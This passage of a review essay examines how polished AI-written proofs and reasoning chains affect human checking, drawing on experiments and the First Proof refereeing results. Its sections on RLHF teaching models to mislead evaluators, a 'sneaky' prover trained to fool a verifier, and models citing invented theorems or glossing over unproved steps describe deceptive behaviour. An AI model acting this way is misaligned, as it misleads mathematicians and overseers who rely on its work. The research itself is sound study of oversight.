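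The paragraph might have helped only by showing people where to look. To test this, a further experiment was run with 24 mathematicians and 39 students, in which the group without text saw a picture with arrows pointing to its important parts. The group with text was still more likely to call the claim definitely true.

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos wanted the paragraph to describe the picture without adding deductive support, but it may have added some. It explained that the second integral equals the area to the left of the curve because the graph of one function is the rotated graph of the other. Someone who sees only the picture has to work out that reason themselves. Some of the extra confidence may therefore have been justified, although a paragraph that adds so little to the picture seems a weak reason to move from "probably" to "definitely".

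### A meaningless equation

An equation can impress readers even when it has no connection with the rest of the text. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 American adults online, all with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research reports. Each rated the quality of two genuine abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson randomly chose one of the abstracts and added a sentence presenting a mathematical model, with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation's symbols did not correspond to anything in either abstract.

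The equation raised ratings by 4.7 points on average, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect depended on the reader's field:

| Field of degree | Readers | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

The changes were not statistically significant for mathematics, science and technology or for medicine. Experience of reading research did not reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than a hundred reports as among those who had read between ten and a hundred.

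Presumably few of these readers were research mathematicians, but the result suggests that technical training helps people ignore irrelevant mathematics. A trained reader can see that an equation about reaction times does not belong in an abstract about prisoners, but a false line in an AI-written proof is harder to spot because it usually has the right symbols in the right places.

### Why polish used to be good evidence

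Research mathematicians do respond to names and added prose when they are unsure about an argument, and this need not be careless. Terence Tao, the Fields medallist who co-wrote the remarks about a proof's "smell", told Live Science in *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasise the wrong things, but that AI "has broken that signal".

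Readers could learn a good deal about whether a human-written proof was correct from how polished it was, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that half of 200 human-written proofs are correct, and that 90 per cent of the correct proofs are polished but only 30 per cent of the incorrect ones are. Then 90 correct and 30 incorrect proofs are polished, so a polished proof has a 75 per cent chance (90 in 120) of being correct, compared with 50 per cent for a proof picked at random. Of the 80 unpolished proofs, only 10 are correct, or 12.5 per cent.

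In a hypothetical set of 200 AI-written proofs, half are again correct, but 95 per cent of both the correct and the incorrect ones are polished. There are 95 polished proofs of each kind, so a polished proof still has a 50 per cent chance of being correct. By Bayes' rule, polish multiplies the odds of correctness by the rate of polish among correct proofs divided by the rate among incorrect ones. This ratio is 0.90/0.30, or 3, for the human authors and 0.95/0.95, or 1, for the AI. A reader who applies the human ratio to the AI's proofs will be 75 per cent confident in a polished one when the right figure is 50 per cent.

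Human authors also get less credit than before for writing careful, polished proofs if readers cannot tell the two sets of proofs apart. The combined pile contains 185 correct and 125 incorrect polished proofs, so polish raises the chance that a proof is correct only to about 60 per cent.

AI-written proofs can still be reliable. If nine in ten of a model's proofs were correct, and style were unrelated to correctness, a proof would have a 90 per cent chance of being correct however polished it was. Readers would have to base their confidence on the model's record with similar problems, or on checking the proof.

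Real values for these rates are not available, but *SnapJudge* (2026) reports related data from programs that detect AI-written mathematics. The programs flagged most of the correct AI proofs, at rates only a few points below those for incorrect ones. They flagged none of the incorrect human proofs, at a setting that allows one false alarm per thousand human texts. This suggests that the style of an AI-written proof has little to do with whether it is correct. However, a language model judged which proofs were correct, and the programs detect AI style, which is not the same as polish that impresses a person.

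In the Scientific American essay *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician describes the same pattern. Chatbots gave clearly expressed arguments that tended to be correct on standard topics and subtly wrong at the cutting edge. For example, every model the mathematician asked made the same false assumption about how a piece of category theory carries over to infinite dimensions. Readers could get some warning of errors from the topic, but not from the writing. The essay predates the much stronger models of 2026, so the topic may now be a weaker clue.

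Polished writing also used to suggest that an author had understood the mathematics. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) recall that one of them gave a journal an opinion on a prominent author's paper and came to suspect that AI had written all of it. He was uneasy, but not because he doubted its correctness. They conclude that AI authorship undermines the presumption that a paper's named author has engaged with the mathematics in the usual way.

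According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Tao has proposed a different test of understanding, in which a result should be published only if its authors can give "a clear, expert-level talk" on it. Such a talk would show that somebody understands the argument, but not that it is correct. Wiles's lectures on his 1993 proof ended in great applause even though the proof contained a gap.

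### Readers who distrust AI text

Some people discount polish in AI-written work, which makes it less likely to mislead them. The mathematician in Scientific American will never trust a language model's proof without being able to verify it. However, no published experiment seems to vary whether a proof is labeled as AI-written, so the evidence about labels comes from other kinds of text.

In the closest experiment, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (*Label Over Logic?*, 2026) asked 505 American adults to rate the logic of 32 news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. On a five-point scale, the fallacious comments averaged 2.40 with no label, 2.53 with an AI label and 3.35 with a label naming a human author. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label. The human label therefore made people more lenient towards faulty reasoning, while the AI label did not make them noticeably more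 suspicious. Experts checking proofs might behave differently from members of the public reading short comments, but if they respond the same way, they would be more lenient towards an AI-written proof submitted under a person's name.

Results for other texts are mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that an AI label made an article seem less accurate to a representative sample of British adults. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found that labels had no reliable effect on how 254 people rated very short stories, although participants thought the stories labeled as human-written had taken far longer to write.

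People can distrust unlabelled AI text only if they recognise it, and polished writing may make that harder. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared human and AI texts in pairs. They found the AI text more readable about 70 per cent of the time, but they tended to assume that a person had written the more readable one. Feedback on their answers weakened this tendency but did not remove it. Readable text may also get less scrutiny. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people revised research abstracts without knowing who had written them. They rated the AI-written abstracts as more readable and changed about 63 fewer characters in them, though those abstracts may have needed less work.

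Clear writing can also help a checker, as the notation *N*(*y*) would have in the false proof about continuous functions. A proof that states what each quantity depends on and gives a reason for each step contains more to check than a terse one. Neither polish nor correctness guarantees this kind of clarity, as *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) points out. The paper also reports that AI is more likely to produce a proof unlike the human one when the statement is more complex.

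Readers may also put less effort into a text that explains more. In *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs*, Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017) gave 21 students a proof with recorded commentary and visual highlighting, and 28 others the same proof on paper. Both groups did about equally well on an immediate test, but two weeks later scores had fallen by 2.8 points out of 18 in the commentary group and by 1.3 in the paper group. In a second experiment, eye tracking showed that students with the commentary put less effort into reading when they were not listening to it. The proof was correct and the students were trying to learn it, not validate it, but a checker who relies on a text's own explanations could easily accept a false one.

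## Do visible reasoning steps help people catch a model's mistakes?

A reasoning chain gives a checker more to examine than a bare answer, but the checker may also rely on it instead of doing their own work. Researchers have tested this by showing people a model's answers with its reasoning and counting the mistakes those people caught. Most participants were students or paid online workers, and the problems were much easier to check than research mathematics. Results vary considerably between experiments, partly because some ways of displaying the reasoning help readers test a step, while others only help them follow it.

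### Planted errors in moral arguments

The largest experiment concerned moral judgement rather than mathematics. For *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues recruited 800 American crowd workers. Each saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, along with a model's step-by-step reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The workers said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

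The researchers checked a set of chains for errors, then left some unchanged and inserted a single error in each of the others. They created omissions by deleting a sentence that the verdict depended on and editing the surrounding text to hide the gap. They created contradictions by rewriting a sentence so that it conflicted with an earlier one, and invented facts by adding a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported. They paired each scenario with two verdicts, one that matched the label in a published collection of moral scenarios and one that did not. The table gives the percentage of workers who reported an error.

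| Chain | All verdicts | Verdict matches the label | Verdict conflicts with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5 | 4 | 27 |
| Omission | 39.4 | 31 | 48 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 55 | 82 |
| Invented fact | 66.3 | 51 | 78 |

When there was no error, 15.5 per cent of readers still reported one. An omission raised that rate by only 24 percentage points, while a contradiction raised it by 54. Readers can see a contradiction on the page, but they have to notice that a deleted premise is missing. Park and colleagues suggest that some readers may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state, which readers of proofs routinely assume, usually correctly.

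Readers reported more errors when the verdict conflicted with the label, including far more in clean chains. The difference in reported errors between contradictory and clean chains was about the same for both kinds of verdict (51 and 55 points), so readers were not reading more carefully when the verdict conflicted with the label. Apparently many people who disagreed with a conclusion assumed the reasoning was faulty. If mathematicians behave the same way, they will be most lenient towards a bad proof of a theorem they already believe.

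Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the chains. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and confident ones used phrases such as "without doubt". Of the readers who saw a confident chain, 40.5 per cent reported an error, compared with 47.0 per cent for neutral wording and 50.4 per cent for hedged wording. Average trust, on a seven-point scale, was 2.70 for both confident and neutral chains and 2.56 for hedged ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error, but they did not report trusting the system more.

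The tone effect is modest and somewhat hard to interpret. The averages seem to include the clean chains, since flawed chains alone would average about 58 per cent. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, although the effect was largest for omissions, most of which readers were already missing.

People who missed an error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 from people who read a reasoning chain without errors. Those who reported the error gave it 1.99. Finding the error may have lowered their trust, or people who distrusted the system from the start may have been more likely to report one.

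These percentages can't be applied to experts checking proofs, because moral questions often have no agreed answer, while a mathematician can settle a doubtful step by working it out. Omissions are probably still hard to catch, though, because a missing premise is just as invisible in a proof.

### A chain or no chain

An experiment can show whether reasoning helps only if some participants see just the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, included such a group in a study of 125 high-school graduates. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam and were meant to be ones participants could follow but not solve. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The table gives the percentage of answers they accepted.

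| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| The full reasoning chain | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| A summary of the chain | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing a model's reasoning chain helped people recognise right answers, but they accepted wrong answers equally often with and without it. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that reasoning chains make people accept answers whether or not they are correct.

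The arguments for and against gave the lowest rate of false acceptance, and would be an easy improvement if the result held up. But each figure in the table comes from only about a hundred judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. The rise from 60.4 to 75.0 per cent is just large enough to take seriously, but the fall from 54.2 to 46.9 is too small.

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When participants said the full chain had helped, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. When they said it had not, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. Some of the students who accepted the converse argument seem to have made a similar mistake.

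### Changing the layout

Plain-text reasoning can be tedious to check, and several groups have tried to present it in a more convenient form. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 American students solutions of four to seven steps to grade-school word problems. One group read ordinary text. The other three used interactive displays that showed the reasoning as separate text steps, as lines resembling computer code, or as a graph linking each result to the quantities it came from. All three displays gave each quantity its own colour and kept a summary of the problem beside the solution.

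| Layout | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The verdicts are weak evidence, because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90 per cent, more than any of the groups, so a display could raise scores just by making people more suspicious. Being more suspicious would not help them find the faulty step, though, so the second column is better evidence that the displays helped. The displays saved little time, and none was significantly faster than plain text. The paper also gives the same test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and time, so at least some of its significance tests are probably misreported.

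Zhou and colleagues took the idea for their colour coding from an earlier experiment in *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), where colours made people worse at catching errors. Nguyen and colleagues had models mark the facts in a question and the places in the answer that used them, then displayed matching passages in the same colour. They asked 63 students to judge answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, with at most two minutes for each. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw the colours, and the other saw the same kind of answers without them.

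The colours cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. Students recognised 84 per cent of the right answers with colours and 79 per cent without, but they also accepted 45 per cent of the wrong answers with colours, compared with 28 per cent without.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right more often than wrong, and estimate that the colours would improve overall accuracy in ordinary use. Their figures suggest this would happen once about three-quarters of the answers are right. But overall accuracy treats every mistake as equally serious. If 90 of 100 answers are right, readers would accept about 71 right answers and 3 wrong ones without colours, and about 76 right answers and between 4 and 5 wrong ones with them. That trade-off might suit a student checking homework but not a mathematician who builds on the accepted results.

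It is uncertain why colours helped in one experiment and did harm in the other. A coloured number in *HoT* shows that the model took it from the question, but the model may still have used it wrongly. Readers may have treated the matching colours as a sign that someone had already checked the work. Zhou and colleagues' displays also showed how each intermediate value came from earlier ones, so a reader could recompute it. But the experiments differed in other ways too, including the time limit, and neither tested this explanation.

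More structure does not always help. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 participants judged six formats of reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logical questions. Readers picked out the planted error in 95.5 per cent of faulty chains written as ordinary step-by-step text, but in 57.1 per cent of those that set out a plan before carrying it out. The plan format still got the most votes as overall favourite (13 of 50). Readers also reported an error in 19.2 per cent of the correct chains that began with a plan, compared with 7.7 per cent for ordinary text.

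With 50 participants, the false-alarm rates are probably 5 out of 26 and 2 out of 26, which are too few false alarms to tell the formats apart. The difference in locating errors is too large to dismiss for the same reason. However, each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some versions with an error and some without, and could have found mistakes by comparing them. Someone checking a single AI-written proof has no correct version to compare it with.

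### Longer chains

All these chains were short, averaging about four steps in the experiment by Lim and colleagues. The chains that models write for themselves can run to more than a hundred steps and include abandoned attempts and corrections. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users of such models examined a chain containing errors and described what made it hard to check. Several said it was too long or had no summary, and four said they could not trace its conclusions back to its premises. Some looked claims up online or compared them with what they already knew.

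A survey of nine volunteers can't show how often people miss errors in long chains, but their complaints fit the eye-tracking studies, which suggest that comparing neighbouring lines is not enough to check a long proof. A model's chain can be even harder to check, because a later step may depend on an earlier one that the model has since revised.

Chen and colleagues built a tool that draws the links between steps and flags suspected errors, and they report favourable interviews with 16 users. *ReTrace* (2025) compared similar displays and found no benefit, but its task was too easy to reveal one. People judged 17 of 18 answers correctly from the raw chain of reasoning, 16 from one visual layout and 17 from the other.

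### Training models to persuade people or to help them check

Researchers who plant errors do not usually try to hide them, but training can make a model's own errors harder to notice if it rewards the model whenever a person approves of its answer. Developers train models this way with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which adjusts a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. A wrong answer that looks right then earns the same reward as a correct one.

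In the 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer from a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training made people more likely to approve of the model's answers but did not make the answers more accurate. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and by 18 points for computer programs. Some of the wrong answers included selective or invented evidence, and some of the faulty programs passed the simple tests that people tried. The training rewarded errors that evaluators missed, so this could happen without the model intending to deceive them.

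The time limits matter because an evaluator with a whole day might have caught many of these errors. However, if training continued for long enough, a new kind of error could still fool the evaluators. Palod and colleagues suggest that this sort of training could explain why arguments written in support of an answer are persuasive, but their experiment did not test the idea because it did not compare a model before and after training. None of the other experiments described here made that comparison either. The 2024 results therefore remain the most direct evidence, and they come from models much weaker than those of 2026.

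Researchers have also tried training models to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues first found that training a model only to get grade-school mathematics problems right could make its solutions harder for people to check. They then trained a small verifier model to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, while a "sneaky" version learned to write incorrect solutions that would fool it.

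The researchers then gave the solutions to people with limited time. As training went on, people became better at judging solutions from the helpful model, which was rewarded for being correct, and worse at judging those from the sneaky model, which was rewarded for being wrong and made increasingly convincing errors. Although the helpful model's solutions became clearer, it was less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers.

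Later work helps explain why rewarding correct answers is not enough to produce steps that a reader can check. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models trained only on valid reasoning chains for grade-school problems still wrote invalid chains for 31.6 per cent of their correct answers on the hardest problems. In another test, the researchers scrambled a tenth of the text in part of each training chain. Models trained on these chains were almost as accurate as before, but none of the chains they wrote passed verification. Someone checking a proof needs valid steps, which a training method that rewards only the final answer does not assess.

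Valid steps may at least be easier to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), 100 people each read one of four kinds of reasoning, including chains from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and chains that an algorithm generated to be verifiably correct. Readers reported the least mental effort for the verifiably correct chains. The study did not measure how many errors people caught, and *HoT* showed that colours can make text quicker to judge but its errors easier to miss.

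### When checking costs less than solving

Some explanations do make people rely less on wrong answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In a hard maze, people who saw only the suggested exit often accepted a wrong one. Highlighting the route reduced this, because following it was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations made little difference in easy mazes, which people could solve anyway, or when the explanation took a lot of effort to check.

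Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In line with this, participants relied less on wrong suggestions when they could earn more money for a correct answer. This suggests that people often accept a model's answer unchecked because they decide checking isn't worth the effort, and that a better explanation can change that decision.

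An explanation that saves effort doesn't necessarily help people catch mistakes, because they may rely on it instead of checking. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023), people judged factual claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or passages retrieved from other sources. They took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanations and 2.5 minutes with the passages, and were about equally accurate, at 74 and 73 per cent. If an explanation is wrong, a reader who has only that explanation has no separate evidence to correct it with.

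*HANSEL* (2026) describes a system that gives people interactive evidence for checking the answers of a web agent, a program that carries out tasks on websites. When the agent was wrong, people gave the right answer 67.9 per cent of the time with the system and 60.7 per cent without it. When the agent was right, the figures were 96.4 and 89.3 per cent. The overall improvement was not statistically significant, but unlike the colours in *HoT*, the evidence did not seem to help people with right answers at the expense of wrong ones.

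Visible reasoning seems to help people catch mistakes when they can use it to test an answer with less work than solving the problem, and when a wrong answer would fail the test. A highlighted route through a maze meets this condition because a false route runs into a wall. Text that is merely easy to follow doesn't meet it, because the reasoning for a wrong answer can also be easy to follow. This condition fits most of the results, but only the maze experiments were designed to vary how much work checking took.

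Some steps in a mathematical proof are much easier to check than to produce, and others are not. If a model writes that 8,051 = 83 × 97, a reader can multiply the two numbers faster than they could find them, and doing so would reveal a wrong pair. If it writes "it follows that the limit is continuous", the reader has to work out why, which may take as much work as proving the step from scratch. A proof can contain hundreds of steps that are easy to check and still depend on one that is hard to check. The results for omissions suggest that readers will often not notice that the hard step needs checking.

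## What did expert referees find wrong in AI-written research proofs?

The fullest record of specialists checking AI-written research proofs comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems problems they have solved but not yet published. The systems therefore cannot look up the answers, and the person who set each problem knows what a proof must contain. First Proof has run three batches of problems, in February, June and October 2026. After the second batch, its organisers published a verdict on every solution with extracts from the referees' reports, so outsiders can see where each proof went wrong.

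### A first round without grades

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten *lemmas*, minor theorems that lead to a larger result, and gave the public a week to prove them with AI. They had already tried publicly available models. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, those models wrote a confident proof for every lemma, but only two of the proofs were correct.

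At the end of the week, OpenAI posted ten attempts by an unreleased model, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon pointed out possible holes in at least one of the six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published six days later, lists five attempts that the company still thought were probably right. It describes the attempt on problem 2 as incorrect, although the people at OpenAI who build mathematical AI had provisionally accepted it.

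OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry, asked it for fuller explanations after experts commented, and chose the best of several attempts, so the results do not show what the model could do alone. Nobody formally graded the solutions, and accounts differ on how many problems were solved. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's systems together solved as many as eight problems at least partly. Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, puts the number at six or more and reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet.

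### Thirty referees and four grades

For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves, with 24 hours and no human help (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three *harnesses*, which are programs that call a model many times and use some of the calls to check or revise its work. One harness, ProofCouncil, came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the other two from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Princeton. ProofCouncil had no answer to one problem because of a technical failure, so there were 39 solutions, each up to 12 pages long.

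Thirty specialists refereed the solutions, with two or three for each. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals, so the referees knew that AI had written a solution but not which system. They chose among four grades:

- essentially flawless, where any objections concern style;
- minor revisions, for a few errors that are easy to correct;
- major revisions, for a flaw that takes significant work to repair;
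- reject, for an approach that nobody can clearly save.

Referees who hesitated between minor and major revisions were to choose "minor" only if they were so confident that a specialist could fix the error that nobody would need to check the correction. This rule is a practical substitute for the word "routinely", which philosophers use, but have failed to define, when they try to say which gaps a proof may contain. A correct, comprehensible solution had to be rated "minor revisions" or better, however bad its writing or citations.

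| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B: UCLA | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| C: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D: Princeton | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Seventeen solutions earned one of the top two grades, and together they covered seven of the ten problems. The Princeton team reported timeouts that corrupted its run, so its system could probably do better than its results show. Referees also flagged missing or wrong references in at least 23 of the 39 solutions, including many that passed.

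These proportions do not apply to mathematics in general. Before the test, the organisers tried the problems on several strong models for up to half an hour each, and none solved any of the ten. They also asked for problems that need a nonstandard insight. The batch therefore contains more failures than a mathematician would meet in everyday use. That makes it a poor guide to how often AI proofs are wrong, but it is still useful for studying the kinds of errors they contain.

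### Detail in the wrong places

Referees repeatedly complained that the solutions covered routine material in meticulous detail but rushed the hardest step. The justification for that step might be only an appeal to "standard arguments", or a citation to a paper that did not contain the claim. Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, told Moskowitz that the solutions had an unusual "texture", with many citations for routine steps and less detail on the most difficult parts.

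All the referees rejected ChatGPT's solution to problem 8. It was readable and covered easy material at length, but its crucial step was a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited several important works irrelevant to the claim. One correct solution to problem 9 also explained easy steps, such as (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1.

Many of these solutions were brief at the step that the system had failed to prove. In a human-written proof, brevity usually suggests that a step is easy, so a reader who trusts that convention will skip the unproved step. A reader who spot-checks a few lines will mostly land on correct ones.

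The editors' summaries show that eight of the 22 failed solutions relied on a citation for a decisive claim or definition, but the cited work did not establish what the solution needed. The claim was not always false. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 presented a statement as known although it is not in the literature, citing one source that proves a special case and another that is irrelevant. The referees thought the statement was probably true and spent a lot of time working out how one might prove it. They debated whether such a solution deserved rejection or major revisions.

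The thin part of a proof is often the hard part, and the three problems that no system solved may show why. Johannes Schmitt, a member of the ProofCouncil team, looked into them and described what he found to Castelvecchi (2026) in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. In some cases, the systems lacked one more unexpected idea that the human solution uses to close the last gap. In others, they had the right outline but could not carry out all the details. In either case, a system can still write a great deal of correct mathematics around the gap.

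At least five of the failed solutions included a statement that they were partial or that something was missing. All of these came from harnesses, and none of ChatGPT's five failures seems to have included such a statement. OpenAI's prompt had told the model to work very hard and not to return until it had a complete proof, and the second batch had no penalty for a wrong answer. Some of the false confidence may have come from the instructions, though the harnesses also differed from ChatGPT in other ways.

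### Three failed proofs

Abouzaid and colleagues label each solution by its problem number and the letter of the AI system that wrote it. In solutions 5C, 3B and 4C, most of the argument was sound or harmless, but the whole proof depended on one bad claim.

**Almost everywhere (5C)**
Problem 5 concerns an equation for a quantity that spreads along a line like heat while random noise disturbs it, with an extra push wherever the quantity is exactly zero. The task was to prove or disprove that the equation has at most one *invariant measure*, a probability distribution over the system's possible states that stays the same as the system evolves.

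ChatGPT correctly showed that an invariant measure exists, which is the easier part. To show that there is only one, it cited a result about *absolute continuity*. Here, absolute continuity means that if the invariant measure gives a set of states probability zero, the system also has probability zero of being in that set at a randomly chosen later time. The real result guarantees this for *almost every* starting state, meaning that any exceptions together have probability zero, but ChatGPT cited it as if it held for every starting state.

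A toy system with two states, left and right, that never leaves its starting state shows why the exceptions matter. The distribution that puts all its probability on "left" is invariant. If the system starts on the left, it never visits the right, so absolute continuity holds for the left state. It fails for the right state, but that state has probability zero, so the property still holds almost everywhere. Yet the distribution that puts all its probability on "right" is also invariant. A second invariant measure can therefore put all its probability on the exceptional states, and only the version of the property without exceptions rules this out.

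The stronger version was labeled the "key point" in the solution, and the error hid the problem's main difficulty. All three referees recommended rejection, and the editors noted that a non-expert would find the fault hard to isolate. ProofCouncil solved the same problem by proving absolute continuity instead of citing it. The central lemma in its proof controls the effect of the extra push. All three referees called that solution essentially flawless, and its method was new to them.

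**False lemma in 3B.** In problem 3, several coins each land heads independently with probability *p*. The coins have weights that add up to 1, and the score is the total weight of the coins that land heads. The task is to find all values of *p* for which, whatever the weights, the score is at least *p* with probability at least *p*.

Some values are easy to rule out. With three coins of equal weight and *p* = 0.4, the score reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins land heads. The probability of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4. UCLA's solution handled 1/2 and 1 correctly and correctly ruled out every other value above 1/3. For the remaining values, it relied on two lemmas presented as consequences of published work. Neither lemma seems to appear in the cited works, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of the lemmas.

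Testing the final answer on examples might not have exposed the fault, because specialists suspect the inequality holds for *p* up to 1/3. The human solution proves it only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, using partial results on a conjecture open for almost 40 years. The mathematicians who set the problem think proving it up to 1/3 may be about as hard as settling that conjecture. Anyone who knew this would be suspicious of a short proof, but someone checking only whether each line followed would not have that reason for doubt.

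ChatGPT's own solution to problem 3 failed in much the same way: it used two similar lemmas that its sources did not contain. Even a slightly weaker version of one of these lemmas is an open conjecture. UCLA's harness used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its base model, so the agreement between the two solutions was not independent evidence for the lemmas.

Solution 4C relied on a theorem that ChatGPT invented. Problem 4 asks for a proof that certain maps from one four-dimensional box to another, which do not enlarge any two-dimensional area, can exist only if the boxes' side lengths satisfy one of two inequalities. ChatGPT stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially equivalent to the problem and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, who set the problem. The paper contains no such statement. The rest of the solution deduced the desired result from the invented theorem. That deduction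 is trivial, so almost every step was valid.

All three referees caught this, and anyone who opened Guth's paper could have caught it too. The error in 5C is much harder to find because its source does discuss absolute continuity. To find it, a checker has to read the exact conditions of the result and understand why the exceptions matter.

### Correct proofs that are hard to check

Poor writing did not reliably indicate an error. All three referees judged UCLA's solution to problem 6 correct and complete, but one found its arguments so interleaved and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". ChatGPT's solution to the same problem also earned the top grade, although it followed the general strategy of the human proof with, in a referee's words, "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

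Other correct solutions left out information that readers need to follow the argument. One used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. Another never said which of several standard ways of computing homology, a tool for counting holes in a shape, it was using. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1 had correct technical details, but a referee called its overview of the strategy misleading at best and perhaps simply false. A checker who relied on this overview to judge the proof's structure could have rejected a valid argument. None of the solutions to problems 2 and 7 contained a figure, although mathematicians in those areas would expect one. Moskowitz reports that some correct solutions took hours to decipher.

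The lucid solution to problem 8 had no proof of its crucial step. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) describes a similar mismatch in economic theory. He had one model tackle a single problem in three ways: in one careful pass, in a contest with a second model that tried to refute its claims, and as a project with several agents and a reviewer. The single pass looked the most finished but had the least verification, while the multi-agent output was full of notes about what remained unproved. This is one example with one operator, and Koren did not verify the mathematics. It still suggests that a trustworthy draft may look worse than an untrustworthy one because careful checking leaves visible warnings in the text.

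### How the errors differ from human ones

Mohammed Abouzaid, the Stanford mathematician who conceived First Proof, told Scientific American about some of the mistakes in the first batch: "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake". A referee still has to check basic points when a proof uses advanced vocabulary fluently, since a model can use terms correctly on one line and violate their definitions on the next.

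The same article describes models citing a result as if it were stronger than it is, as happened a few months later in 5C, or burying a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not directly involved in the project, contrasts this with students, who make errors unintentionally. "The models are not very honest," he says. The referees' reports cannot show whether the models are being dishonest, but a checker has the same text to check either way.

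The AI solutions also stood out for missing acknowledgements. Problem 2 is a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had recently published, and ProofCouncil's solution adapted his paper, in places line by line. It reused his terms and labels but never cited him. Both referees objected, and a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper for this. The omission is unfair to Schwartz, and it also makes the proof harder to check, because a referee who knows that an argument follows a published proof can compare the two and concentrate on what has changed.

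First Proof did not measure whether human authors make fewer errors of these kinds. A single referee read each human solution before the test, and the authors revised some in response, but nobody graded human and AI solutions together without knowing which was which. People also write "by standard arguments" in place of steps they have never worked through. Abouzaid's and Litt's remarks are informed impressions, and testing them would require a blind review of human and AI drafts proving the same theorems.

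### Classifying the failures

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee sorted the failures of the first batch into four kinds, using the organisers' published comments on the models' attempts. The table gives one of their examples of each kind and what a checker would have to do to find it.

| Kind of failure | Example | What finds it |
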